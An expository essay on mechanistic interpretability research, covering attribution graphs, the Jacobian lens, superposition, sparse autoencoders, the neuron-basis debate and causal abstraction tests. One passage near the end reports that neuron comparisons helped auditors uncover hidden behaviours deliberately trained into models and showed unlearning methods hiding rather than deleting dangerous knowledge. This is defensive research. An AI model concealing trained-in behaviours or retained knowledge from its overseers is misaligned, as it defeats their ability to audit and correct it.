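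Lillicrap and Kording suggested that a network is hard to explain when its task has no short description. Addition has a very short description, but a network can still do it with a long list of rules. The small networks learned only one task, and their mechanism can be described in half a page. Researchers can name the kinds of rules the language models use and give examples, but explaining every sum fully would require the whole list.

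### Tracing one answer through a model

Wang and colleagues explained attention heads but not the MLP layers, whereas *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) mainly explained the MLP layers. The paper studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model, using attribution graphs, which are diagrams of the steps from one prompt to one output.

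An MLP neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so Lindsey and colleagues used features instead of neurons as the parts of their explanation. Features are patterns inside a network, and the researchers trained a second network to reproduce the MLP layers' outputs using 30 million of them. Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to something recognisable, such as mentions of Texas. The researchers call the model with this second network in place of its MLP neurons the replacement model.

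Because the substitute makes mistakes, the team adds "error nodes" for each prompt to make up the difference between what the original model computed and what the features computed. Nobody can interpret these nodes, but they show how much of the calculation the features miss. The team also copies the original model's attention patterns and holds them fixed, so an attribution graph of the sentence about Mary and John would not explain why the name movers attend to "Mary", which is the main thing Wang and colleagues wanted to explain.

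If attention is held fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier ones. Suppose a feature that promotes "Austin" receives 5 units from Texas features, 3 from features that promote the names of capitals, 1 directly from "Dallas" and 1 from error nodes. The graph would show where nine-tenths of the feature's input came from. The team then removes the less important nodes and connections and groups similar features by hand, so the final diagram is much simpler than the model.

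Their introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could have worked this out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it could have memorised the answer. The graph contained both routes. "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "say a capital" features to promote "Austin", and a shortcut bypassed Texas.

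The graph describes the replacement model, so the team tested the graph's predictions on the original model. When they inhibited the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened but the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they inhibited the "say a capital" features, the model continued with something other than a capital. In the most convincing test, they turned off the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt and turned on the "California" features they had found in a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

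That result would be hard to explain without a step that represents the state. Some of the other agreement between the graph and the model is weaker evidence, because the team's method holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that certain effects will match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give the most weight to changes in the model's output.

They also traced how the model writes rhyming couplets. Features for a possible rhyme word, such as "rabbit", were active before the model began the second line, and changing those features changed the line's ending. But they found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan or the features didn't capture all of its plans.

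Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried. This estimate is a judgement about prompts rather than a measure of how much of the model they have explained, so it can't be compared with the 87% for the name circuit. They chose their published examples from the successes, and even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work. Each graph also covers only one prompt, so researchers have to trace more prompts or test the same features elsewhere to learn whether the model finds other capitals in the same way.

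Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* lists two follow-ups from July 2025: a way to include attention in the graphs, and a simple model of how the substitute features can misrepresent the original model's computation. Other groups have since extended the method. Attribution graphs usually explain why one word became more likely, but *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces the circuits that let a probe detect a more general concept. *DifFRACT* (2026) adapts circuit tracing to an image generator, FLUX.1[schnell], using substitute features that depend on how far the model has got in generating the image. Its graphs still hold attention fixed for each prompt.

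### Reading the intermediate steps

In July 2026 Anthropic's researchers published a coarser kind of explanation in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, gives a ranked list of the words that a model's activations at a given layer make it more likely to say, now or later. It doesn't trace connections between features.

At each position in a text, a transformer keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, that every layer reads and adds to. If we nudge the numbers at layer ℓ, the numbers at the final layer will change too, both at that position and at later ones. A table called the Jacobian records how much each final number changes for a small change in each earlier one. The researchers average this table over many positions in 1,000 texts:

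J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

Here h_ℓ and h_final are the residual stream at layer ℓ and at the last layer. The method multiplies the activations by J_ℓ and then applies the model's usual last step, which scores every word in its vocabulary. Averaging over texts matters because a single text would mix the model's general tendency to mention a concept with its current use of that concept.

The lens also gives each word a direction in activation space, and the researchers can use these directions to swap one concept for another. If an activation contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 units of "ant", the swap changes these to 0.5 and 3 and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 normally answers 8. After the swap it answered 6, though neither animal's name appeared in the prompt or the answer.

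The team repeated this with 50 two-step questions. The swap changed the model's top answer to the one that fit the swapped-in concept in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the animals took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answers, so the animal seems to be a real intermediate step. If the animal swap worked only because the "spider" direction contains a little of the answer "8", both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

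In another test, Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the list at successively later layers. This shows which intermediate results the model uses, but not how it adds 4 and 17. The lens would give the same list whether the model used trigonometry or a set of heuristics. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested, also distinguishes finding a model's variables from finding its algorithms, and clearly classes the J-lens as a method for finding variables.

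### A shared space for concepts

More broadly, the paper claims that these word directions form a shared workspace. The researchers define the "J-space" as the activations that a few word directions, typically no more than 25, can produce together. The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activations, but it seems to contribute disproportionately to multi-step reasoning.

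They tested this on 90 two-step questions. To avoid relying on the lens, they estimated each intermediate concept by averaging activations from prompts that implied it. They then split each estimate into the part inside the J-space and the much larger part outside. Swapping the inside part redirected the answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the outside part. When they stopped the outside part from influencing the J-space, its success rate fell to 6%.

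If the space is shared, many processes should be able to use the same concept. The researchers replaced "France" with "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model answered correctly for China each time. Across 16 kinds of question, however, the standard swap succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, and doubling its strength raised this to 101. Swapping countries worked best, while swapping number words worked poorly. The lens may not match the way the model represents small numbers, or the model may handle them elsewhere.

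Some tasks don't seem to use the J-space at all. When the researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and asked for a famous author in that language, swapping "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish despite the swap. The lens showed "Spanish" in both cases, so the word's presence wasn't enough to tell whether the model was using it.

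The team also removed the ten strongest word directions at each position over a range of layers. With the widest range, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while performance on tasks such as judging sentiment or answering multiple-choice questions hardly fell. Performance on maths problems fell much less when the model could write out its working. This result is broader than any single circuit provides, but it only shows which tasks depend on these directions and doesn't explain how the model does each task.

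The name "workspace" comes from global workspace theory, which holds that the brain makes information conscious by making it available to many specialised processes at once. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who work on the theory as it applies to the brain, exchanged several rounds of questions with the Anthropic team while the team was still revising its paper. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they mark the findings that arrived after their first draft. The Anthropic paper takes no position on whether models have experiences, and its results about intermediate steps would still hold even if the comparison with the brain were wrong.

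The lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single entry in the model's vocabulary, and it lists them without showing how they relate to one another. Some of its lists make no sense to anyone. The researchers also don't know what causes a concept to enter the J-space, and they can't predict which tasks will use it.

### How well the lens travels

Attempts to use the lens on other models have had mixed results. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, the reviewer and two colleagues tried it on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. They reproduced the results on translation and misspelled words, but not those on poetry or arithmetic, perhaps because of their own mistakes or because the model was weaker. On two-step questions, unlike in the Claude results, swapping the answer worked better than swapping the intermediate step, so the model may not have been taking two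 steps. The reviewer suspects that the questions were too easy and used pairs such as France and Paris, whose representations are closely related. The reviewer still finds the overall case for a shared working memory convincing.

*J-Lens* reports that the lens did worse on GPT-2 small and medium than the logit lens, an older method that applies the model's last step directly to earlier activations. *J-Lens* used at most 150 texts instead of 1,000, but this probably doesn't explain the result, because the original team found that ten were almost enough. The lens may suit larger models better. Anthropic's researchers studied large production models and said they didn't know whether smaller ones had a workspace.

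The original paper did not establish whether the first third of a model's layers really contains nothing that the lens could read. *R-lens* found that the tool caused some of this apparent emptiness. Its version of the lens changes how the calculation passes backwards through the layers, so fewer errors build up. For a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the new lens showed "Japan" at layer 2, while the J-lens didn't show it until layer 14. In nearly all the models tested, removing the directions the new lens found also reduced accuracy more than removing those the J-lens found.

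Ayonrinde and Lindsey (*Circuits Updates*, October 2026) combined that change with one of their own in a "J++ lens". The original lens gives every position in its sample texts equal weight, though some contribute mostly noise. The J++ lens sorts activations into clusters, calculates a separate Jacobian for each, and learns how much weight to give each one. In practice, this mostly means discarding the bad clusters. The result is still one table per layer, so researchers can use it exactly as they used the original. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that it finds intermediate steps more reliably than either earlier version, though they present the work as preliminary.

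*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (November 2026) finds that the J-spaces of language and vision models roughly match after one is rotated, and that the match extends to video models. The models therefore seem to arrange concepts in similar ways, though they encode them with different numbers.

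## Do artificial networks have one natural set of parts?

Wang and colleagues explained a transformer's behaviour in terms of attention heads, Lindsey and colleagues used learned features, and the J-lens picks out directions that correspond to words. If one of these ways of dividing a network were correct for every question, researchers could eventually complete a single list of parts. Otherwise, each explanation might need its own list.

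### Why researchers moved away from neurons

Neurons are the obvious candidates for a network's natural parts, because engineers build networks out of them. Researchers began by studying neurons one at a time and found that many in image classifiers responded to recognisable things. Others, which researchers call polysemantic, seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The most famous, in the image classifier InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models seemed no easier to understand, and in October 2023 Anthropic's researchers wrote that the neuron had turned out not to be "a natural unit for human understanding".

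The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons. Each feature gets its own direction in activation space, and the directions overlap. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates this with two neurons that represent five concepts.

Suppose the five concepts are arrows from the centre of a circle, 72 degrees apart, and the two neurons' activations are the coordinates of a point. To read off a concept, we measure how far the point lies along its arrow. If only "dog" is active, with a strength of 1, the readings are 1 for "dog", cos 72° = 0.31 for its two neighbours, and cos 144° = −0.81 for the other two. Ignoring readings below 0.5 correctly leaves only "dog".

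Now suppose "dog" and "heart" are both active, and "apple" lies between them on the circle. "Dog" and "heart" each read 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, while "apple" reads 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62. The same rule now picks out "apple", which is inactive, and misses both active concepts.

Superposition therefore works well only if few concepts are active at once. This is plausible for language, since most sentences have nothing to do with Texas or spiders. Anthropic's researchers tested the idea on a tiny network that had to represent 400 features with 30 neurons, and it used overlapping directions. If large models do the same, each neuron helps represent many features, and looking at one neuron alone reveals very little.

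### Training a second network to find the parts

Researchers responded by looking for the directions themselves, usually with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. Let x be the model's activations at some point in a text. The autoencoder calculates a strength f, never negative, for every feature in its dictionary. It then multiplies each strength by that feature's fixed direction d and adds up the results, along with a constant b:

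x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

Training adjusts the autoencoder to make this quantity as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activations and the rewritten ones. The second is the sparsity penalty, which pushes most of the strengths to zero. Without it, the autoencoder could mix thousands of features at once, and nobody could interpret the result. Every direction has a length of 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by using tiny strengths and long directions, without making the strengths sparse. Researchers choose λ and the size of the dictionary.

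The first results were encouraging. When Anthropic's researchers announced *Towards Monosemanticity* in 2023, they said that the next main obstacle to interpreting large models was "engineering rather than science".

But the rewritten activations lose a lot of information. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimates that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time into a language model usually made its predictions about as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Tracing a circuit through several layers means inserting several autoencoders, which could make the predictions even worse.

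The formula also leaves out what the network later does with x. A sparse autoencoder finds a compact way to describe activations, but the parts of that description may not be the ones the network's later layers use.

### Features that split

The list of features also depends on the size of the dictionary. When Anthropic's researchers used a small dictionary on their one-layer model, they found a single feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. In an example of feature splitting, a larger dictionary had three features instead: one for the letters in base64, one for the digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text.

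In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues tested whether any dictionary could be canonical, meaning a unique and complete list of features that don't break down further.

To test whether a smaller dictionary of features was complete, researchers moved features into it from a larger one. Some could replace a similar existing feature. Others improved the reconstruction when added, so the smaller dictionary had been missing something. To find out whether the features break down further, the researchers trained another sparse autoencoder on the first one's feature directions. Many of these directions were combinations. For example, a feature for Einstein broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

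So the small dictionaries were incomplete, and many features in the large ones were compounds. Leask and colleagues suggested that researchers either look for canonical units another way or choose the dictionary size that suits their task.

The sparsity penalty can produce compounds by itself. Suppose a network represents colour and shape along two directions at right angles, and a red square has a strength of 1 along each. A dictionary that contains "red" and "square" describes the red square exactly, with strengths that add up to 2. If the dictionary also has a "red square" direction halfway between them, it can describe the same activations exactly with a single strength of √2 (about 1.41). Training favours the smaller total, so a dictionary with room for extra directions will tend to include "red square" even if the network represents colour and shape separately.

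### Do networks have joints?

The philosophical dispute is about what to conclude from this. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's aspiration as "carving neural networks at their joints", a metaphor from Plato. On this realist view, a trained network has natural parts whether or not researchers can find them. Williams and colleagues call this the assumption of a "One True Decomposition".

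Williams and colleagues think researchers should stop assuming that a network has one correct decomposition, and should instead judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. In support, they cite feature splitting and the levels and overlapping divisions that biologists work with. They add that dropping the assumption may help researchers tell a real obstacle from something their own method has produced.

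The red square example shows why feature splitting is weak evidence for this view. The network in that example has two separate directions, and the penalty produces the third entry in the dictionary. So a method can fail to single out one of two lists even when one of them is correct. The example doesn't prove realism either, because it starts from the assumption that the network keeps colour and shape apart.

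A better test would start from parts that don't depend on the settings of a tool. Williams and colleagues' own standard allows for such parts. If one set of parts were best for predicting a network, controlling it and detecting its faults, that set would differ little in practice from the true one.

Some researchers no longer make a complete list of a network's parts their first priority. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on fully understanding models by decomposing them into interpretable components. Over the past year, the team has moved towards work that could soon help with safety, and towards describing models at different levels of abstraction. Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency, so the change is little evidence either way on whether networks have one natural set of parts.

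### The car neuron reconsidered

Nick Cammarata helped make the case for superposition as a co-author of *Zoom In* (2020), which made the strange neurons of InceptionV1 famous. In October 2026, as a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this case was a mistake, that he and his colleagues had misread those neurons, and that neurons are the parts to study after all.

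The neuron that responded to cats and cars seems to detect a V shape that both share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of reporting by MIT Technology Review. The Chinese technology site Leiphone, in *推翻一切！* (2026), adds that pointed fox faces and V-shaped jets of water also activate it, while round things have the opposite effect. The older method generated an image to activate the neuron as strongly as possible. Because the training photographs included so many cats and dogs, these images tended to include whiskers and fur, which made the neuron look like an animal detector.

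Another example from *Zoom In* had been the main evidence for superposition in a real network. The network appeared to spread a car feature across a set of dog neurons in the next layer, so that later layers could recover it. Cammarata says no later neuron reads that combination. According to Leiphone's account of Cammarata's reinterpretation, the "dog" neurons detect symmetrical objects facing the camera, which can be dogs or cars, and the signal then passes to separate circuits for each.

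Cammarata also tried to force superposition, in which a network packs unrelated features into the same neurons because it has too few. Leiphone reports that he cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. Each of the ten neurons had a broader version of a recognisable function, rather than the expected mix of unrelated features. For instance, one neuron for curves and loops replaced ten that had each detected curves at a different angle.

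This is good evidence that a shortage of neurons doesn't always lead to arbitrary packing, though it comes from one layer of one image classifier. It is consistent with the result from the tiny network, whose 400 features were designed to be unrelated. That network had no similar features to merge, whereas photographs contain many similar curves.

Cammarata attributes most neurons that still look polysemantic to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts responding to related patterns as training continues. One language-model neuron began by detecting "iy", then came to detect "diy", and finally responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think the neuron had two unrelated functions.

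### What the 90% figure counts

Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of a model's neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. In many current models, a neuron multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs:

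a = SiLU(gate) × up

The SiLU function is close to zero when the gate is well below zero and roughly equal to the gate when the gate is well above zero. If the gate is 2, SiLU gives about 1.76. Multiplying that by an "up" value of 3 gives an activation of about 5.3, and an "up" value of −3 gives about −5.3. The neuron adds its activation times a fixed vector to the residual stream, so positive and negative activations push the model in opposite directions. It makes sense to describe the two separately, but the neuron can still have two functions even if each sign has only one.

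The 90% also depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata says so and warns against treating the number as precise. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so how many jobs it has depends on how weak a response researchers count. It also depends on which things they judge to be similar. Much the same activity can be described as "V shapes", which is one job, or as "cats and cars", which sounds like two.

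*Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. His criticism was fair in October, when the evidence for language models consisted mostly of examples and preliminary audits. Goodfire published its measurements the following month.

### Goodfire's measurements

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied another open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. (Tigges had also worked on Leask and colleagues' paper about canonical units.) The model is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token (a word or part of a word) to a few of many small MLP networks called experts.

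The team first asked how many neurons matter at any one moment. When they set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero, the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence therefore comes from its rare strong activations, and a description can concentrate on those. The damage is harder to judge, because, as Bushnaq had pointed out, a small-looking rise in loss can undo a lot of training, especially in a good model. That applies to neurons as much as to autoencoders.

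To find the jobs each neuron does, Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier components drive it and which later ones use its output. They grouped cases with similar connections into "modes", rather than judging whether the texts that activate the neuron seem alike. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly everything they did. One example is a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

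AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron they studied, and the team tested these descriptions in two ways. A judge model given only the description could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The team also replaced the neuron's strong activations with ones predicted from the description, which recovered 73% of the restorable damage from ablating the neuron. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than any text in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

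The 95% result comes from the least demanding test, because random text rarely resembles whatever a neuron responds to. A description of the Colorado neuron would pass this test even if the neuron responded equally to Wyoming. The simulation is a much harder test, because it has to predict how strongly the neuron responds to each token, and a wrong prediction damages the model's output.

### What a neuron adds to the output

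Shone and Dunlap (2026) also studied neurons in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a project in Anthropic's fellowship programme. They examined what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. They used the J-lens to read each neuron's contribution and tested their conclusions by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for questions about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron adds "John". Without this connection, the neuron would look polysemantic. An automated description based only on what activates the neuron doesn't mention the name.

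Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This measure differs from Cammarata's because a neuron that contributed one concept at one time and an unrelated concept at another would not count towards the 1%. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Facts are spread over many neurons, as earlier researchers thought, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

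Together with Goodfire's tests, this is strong evidence that most neurons in these models can be described. But neurons may not be the best parts to divide a network into, and describing them may not explain what the network does. The transistors in the 6502 processor are even easier to describe, since each is a switch, but engineers explain the processor in terms of adders and registers.

### Are neurons the best parts?

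Finding the best parts for a purpose requires comparing the alternatives. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoders do, and used neurons to trace circuits. This removes one of the main advantages of learned features. Using neurons also avoids the need to train a second network and correct its errors.

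*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared neurons with trained tools on practical tasks. Adjusting neurons changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. How well neurons compared therefore depended on the purpose, which is roughly what Williams and colleagues would expect. A realist could answer that a classifier is a detector, not a candidate for a part of the network.

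Neurons also can't be the only parts, since attention heads perform much of the computation in the name circuit. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks superposition probably occurs in the residual stream, where there is much more need to save space. She doubts that it also occurs in the MLP neurons, partly because having it everywhere would produce too much interference. She adds that a method for splitting up a model's weights found fewer active components in the MLP layers than there are neurons. If she is right, Cammarata and the defenders of superposition are each correct about a different place in the same model.

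According to *Media Monitor*, Cammarata says it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. If later layers mostly respond to particular combinations, a list of single neurons would be accurate but would divide the network too finely for many questions.

### From describing neurons to explaining behaviour

Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that Cammarata's essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. His 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be right, because someone could know what nearly every neuron responds to without knowing how the neurons together produce an answer. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but said it did not change the big picture much. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) also reports Nanda's complaint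 that the work uses the word "readable" too loosely.

Part of the difficulty is the number of neurons involved. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated Goodfire's sparsity test on 23 open models, measuring how many neurons each had to keep per token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. At ten words per neuron, describing all 286,000 would take nearly 3 million words for a single token. The number rose with model size in all four families that don't use a mixture-of-experts design, though in one by a factor of only 1.4.

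inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's figure looks less impressive when it includes an expert that is always active, which Goodfire had left untouched. The model then keeps about 18% of its active neurons rather than 7.8%. None of this tests Cammarata's 90%, which inneratom-ai plans to check separately, and nobody would need to read all 286,000 descriptions to explain one behaviour. Researchers would still need a way to tell which ones to read.

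They would also need to know how the neurons affect one another, and a network's organisation may be harder to work out than its parts. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, argue that this would be hard even with a perfect list of features, because the features interact through a residual stream that has too few dimensions to keep them all separate. In the circle of five concepts, "dog" and "apple" overlap by 0.31. Any component that writes "dog" therefore has an apparent connection to any component that reads "apple", even if the connection is useless or harmful. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many such connections went unused across millions of tokens because the two features were never active together.

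Another worry is the choice of texts. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) compares Goodfire's claims with one of the original reasons for studying circuits, which was to explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour. A description that predicts a neuron's activity well on ordinary text may fail on unusual prompts, where unexpected behaviour is most likely.

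The best reply so far comes from Shone and Dunlap's practical tests. Examining neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that developers had trained into models. It also helped explain why most of the "unlearning" methods Shone and Dunlap tested, which are meant to delete dangerous knowledge, appear to hide it instead. In both cases, the researchers compared each neuron in the altered model with the same neuron in the original, which gave them a short list to examine. Such a list is much harder to make without an earlier version of the model or without knowing which behaviour to look for.

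## Can experiments single out one explanation?

Researchers who agree on which parts of a network to study can still disagree about what those parts compute. For example, exclusive-or (XOR) takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. One way to compute it is "(a or b) and not (a and b)". Another is "(a and not b) or (b and not a)".

| a | b | a or b | a and b | a and not b | b and not a | output |
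|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both methods give the right output for all four inputs, so nobody could tell from a system's behaviour alone which one it uses. But their intermediate values differ. When both inputs are 1, the first method's two intermediate values are both 1, while the second method's are both 0.

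An explanation is identifiable if the available evidence rules out every other explanation. The method a system uses to compute XOR is not identifiable from its inputs and outputs alone, but it might be if researchers can also intervene inside the system.

### Swapping values inside a network

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, set out the theory behind a common test. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if interventions on the algorithm match interventions on the network. The comparison needs two translations. One, τ, turns the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables, and the other, ω, turns interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. For every intervention i that ω covers,

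τ(network after i) = algorithm after ω(i)

Researchers mostly use interchange interventions, a form of activation patching. They copy a network's activity on one input into its run on another, make the same swap in the algorithm, and check whether the network and the algorithm give the same output. The share of swaps for which they do is the interchange-intervention accuracy.

Here is a small network for XOR with two hidden units, P and Q:

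P = 1 if a + b ≥ 1, otherwise 0

Q = 1 if a + b ≥ 2, otherwise 0

output = 1 if P − Q ≥ 1, otherwise 0

To test the first method, suppose P carries "a or b" and Q carries "a and b". On the input (1, 1), Q is 1. If we save that value and insert it into a run on (0, 1), P and Q are both 1 and the output changes from 1 to 0. The first method predicts the same change. Its predictions also match the results of all the other swaps, so the accuracy is 100%.

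To test the second method, suppose that P carries "a and not b". On the input (0, 1), P is 1. If we insert that value into a run on (0, 0), the network outputs 1. The second method predicts 0, because "a and not b" is 0 for both inputs. Across all 16 pairs of inputs, the method's prediction matches the network's output for only 10, and supposing that Q carries "a and not b" instead does no better. No reading of P and Q would make the second method fit, because it has to distinguish (0, 1) from (1, 0), and P and Q have the same values for both.

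Trained networks are rarely this tidy. Geiger and colleagues describe one that learned to judge whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A natural guess is that the network judges each pair and then compares the two judgements. Researchers could not match those steps to groups of neurons, but after rotating the layer's activation space they could match each step to a set of directions. A method called distributed alignment search learns such a rotation by adjusting it until swaps have the effects that the algorithm predicts.

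### Counting every explanation of a small network

The swap test rejected one of two methods in the toy network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues investigated whether such tests usually leave only one explanation in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025). They trained networks small enough for a computer to check a huge number of candidate explanations. Their first example was a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that learned XOR.

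Some researchers look for a circuit first and interpret it afterwards. One team using this strategy ran every possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", that fitted its activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

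Other researchers start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. Méloux and colleagues tried this with just two algorithms, and 159 ways of mapping them onto the neurons passed every swap test. These included mappings for both algorithms.

As the team widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first one. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, but the decline levelled off after four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

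These counts exaggerate how much the explanations disagree. In one XOR network that Méloux and colleagues report in detail, four of 56 formulas for XOR passed the swap tests. None of the four uses "a and not b". They all use "a or b" and "a and b" or their negations, and two are the same calculation with 0 and 1 relabelled.

The circuit-first count also includes near-duplicates. Suppose a neuron receives two signals, "the inputs are not both 1" and "neither input is 1". Whenever the second is true, the first is too. A gate that computes "first or second" therefore always gives the same result as one that copies the first, yet the count includes both as separate interpretations.

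A more serious ambiguity is that two different neurons in the same network could each serve as "a or b", and the explanation passed the tests whichever one the researchers chose. A researcher who found only one would have a perfect score and might never look for the other.

### When any network matches any algorithm

Geiger and colleagues' definition does not limit how complicated the translation from activations to variables can be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the test becomes trivial without such a limit. Under five assumptions, every pairing of a network with an algorithm for the task it performs has a translation that makes the two match perfectly.

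Two of the assumptions matter most. The first is that each layer keeps enough information to identify the input, so a powerful enough translation can recover the input and calculate any variable the algorithm uses. The second is that, for every possible output, some state of the layer produces it, so the translation can turn each swap into a state that produces the output the algorithm predicts. The other, milder assumptions are that there are countably many inputs, that the algorithm's steps fit into the network in the right order, and that the network performs the task correctly.

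The toy XOR network avoided this problem because P and Q do not identify the input. Suppose we add a third hidden unit, R, that copies a but does not affect the output. The three units together distinguish all four inputs, so a translation can now be used to recover "a and not b" from them. If activations can take any value, as they can in most networks, the translation can also turn each swap into values of P and Q that give the second method's answer. The second method would then pass with 100%, although the network still computes XOR from P and Q exactly as before.

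Sutter and colleagues showed that a computer can learn such translations in practice. They tested Pythia, a family of language models, on sentences like the one about Mary and John. Their algorithm had one intermediate variable, the order in which the names appear. With a complicated, non-linear translation, swaps matched the algorithm 100% of the time even in models with random weights, which cannot do the task.

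Restricting the translation to rotations restores much of the test's value, because the test can once again fail. One model with 410 million parameters started to learn the task around step 3,000 of training. An eight-layer translation gave nearly perfect accuracy from the start of training, whereas a rotation's accuracy roughly followed the model's progress and came close only when the model was fully trained.

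Restricting the search to rotations still assumes something about how networks store information. Geiger and colleagues mention small networks that store sequences in a way no rotation could reveal, so researchers who allow only rotations would miss such cases. If they allow any transformation, they will find a match everywhere, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled limit in between. Even rotations sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so the rotation may have supplied part of the answer.

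Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and compare it to an older puzzle. The philosophers Hilary Putnam, in 1988, and John Searle, in 1992, argued that on a loose enough definition, almost any physical object runs almost any program. Geiger and colleagues reply that a network can implement an algorithm in this minimal sense without the algorithm explaining much. A good explanation should also predict what happens in new cases. For example, if a child compares pairs of shapes and faces by judging each pair and then comparing the judgements, the child should also be able to compare pairs of arrows.

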